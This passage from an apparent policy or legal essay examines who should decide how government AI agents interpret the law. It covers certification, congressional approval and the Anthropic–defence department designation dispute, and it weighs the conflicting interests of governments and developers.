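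A government could also misuse certification to punish a company, perhaps by withholding it from a developer whose agents refused too many government orders. Lin found that the department prepared its stated grounds for the supply-chain designation one business day after Hegseth publicly announced it. The day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Developers would need written reasons for any denial of certification, a chance to respond and a right to appeal to a court.

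Congress could require its own approval before the government gives AI agents the most dangerous tasks, which might include commanding troops inside the country or erasing official records. Congress could not leave the decision to a committee, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must normally pass a bill and present it to the president to change legal rights and duties. But it could ban a use outright and lift the ban by statute, and that statute could specify the agent's method and default. Both houses and the president would then make the main choices together.

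Merely informing Congress would achieve much less. The statute in the California case required Hegseth to tell congressional committees why the designation was necessary and to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Hegseth sent letters to the committees, but they did not describe any alternatives the department had considered. A rule requiring agencies to notify Congress before deploying law-following agents could produce equally uninformative letters.

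Congress could not vote on every new model, so it would have to approve types of use and rely on tests to show that each new model still met the conditions. The developer would influence those tests and would know far more than legislators about what the tests missed. Approval also gives little protection when one party controls the presidency and both houses. Congress could make each approval expire after a few years unless a later Congress, perhaps with a different majority, renewed it.

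### A government reading its own limits

All of these forms of public control face the objection that a government choosing how its AI reads the law has a stake in the choice. The laws that matter most here limit what officials may do, and officials generally prefer loose limits. An administration could choose agents that defer to its own lawyers, announce that the agents follow the law, and get much the same obedience as it would from AI henchmen. Officials could also excuse their orders by claiming that an impartial machine had found them legal.

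Leaving the choice with developers does not remove that interest, because developers want government contracts. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that, if the government's measures came back into force, its revenue from defence contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Losses like that give a company a strong reason to choose whatever method its customer prefers. Anthropic refused, but Hegseth had told it that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. A developer choosing under that pressure may adopt the method the government wants, without a public vote or published reasons.

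Another reply is that a government contains bodies with different interests. Legislators who write rules years ahead do not know which party will hold the presidency when the rules apply, so they have some reason to choose rules they would accept in opposition. Courts are also part of the government, and they regularly rule against it. The objection is therefore strongest when the official who gives the orders also chooses the method, and weaker when a legislature has fixed the method in advance and courts can review the results. However, a party that expects to stay in power long has less reason for restraint, and some disputes never reach a court.

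The choice could also be divided so that nobody controls all of it. A legislature could set the default, an outside body could test the agents, and the developer could remain free not to sell an agent it thought would obey plainly illegal orders. Refusing to sell would give the developer no say in how the government uses other suppliers' agents. During the dispute, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to a competitor, and even the court that ruled against the government accepted that the department could pick its own supplier. But Henderson warned that, under the majority's decision, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. If the full court lets that decision stand, a developer may find it expensive to refuse to sell.
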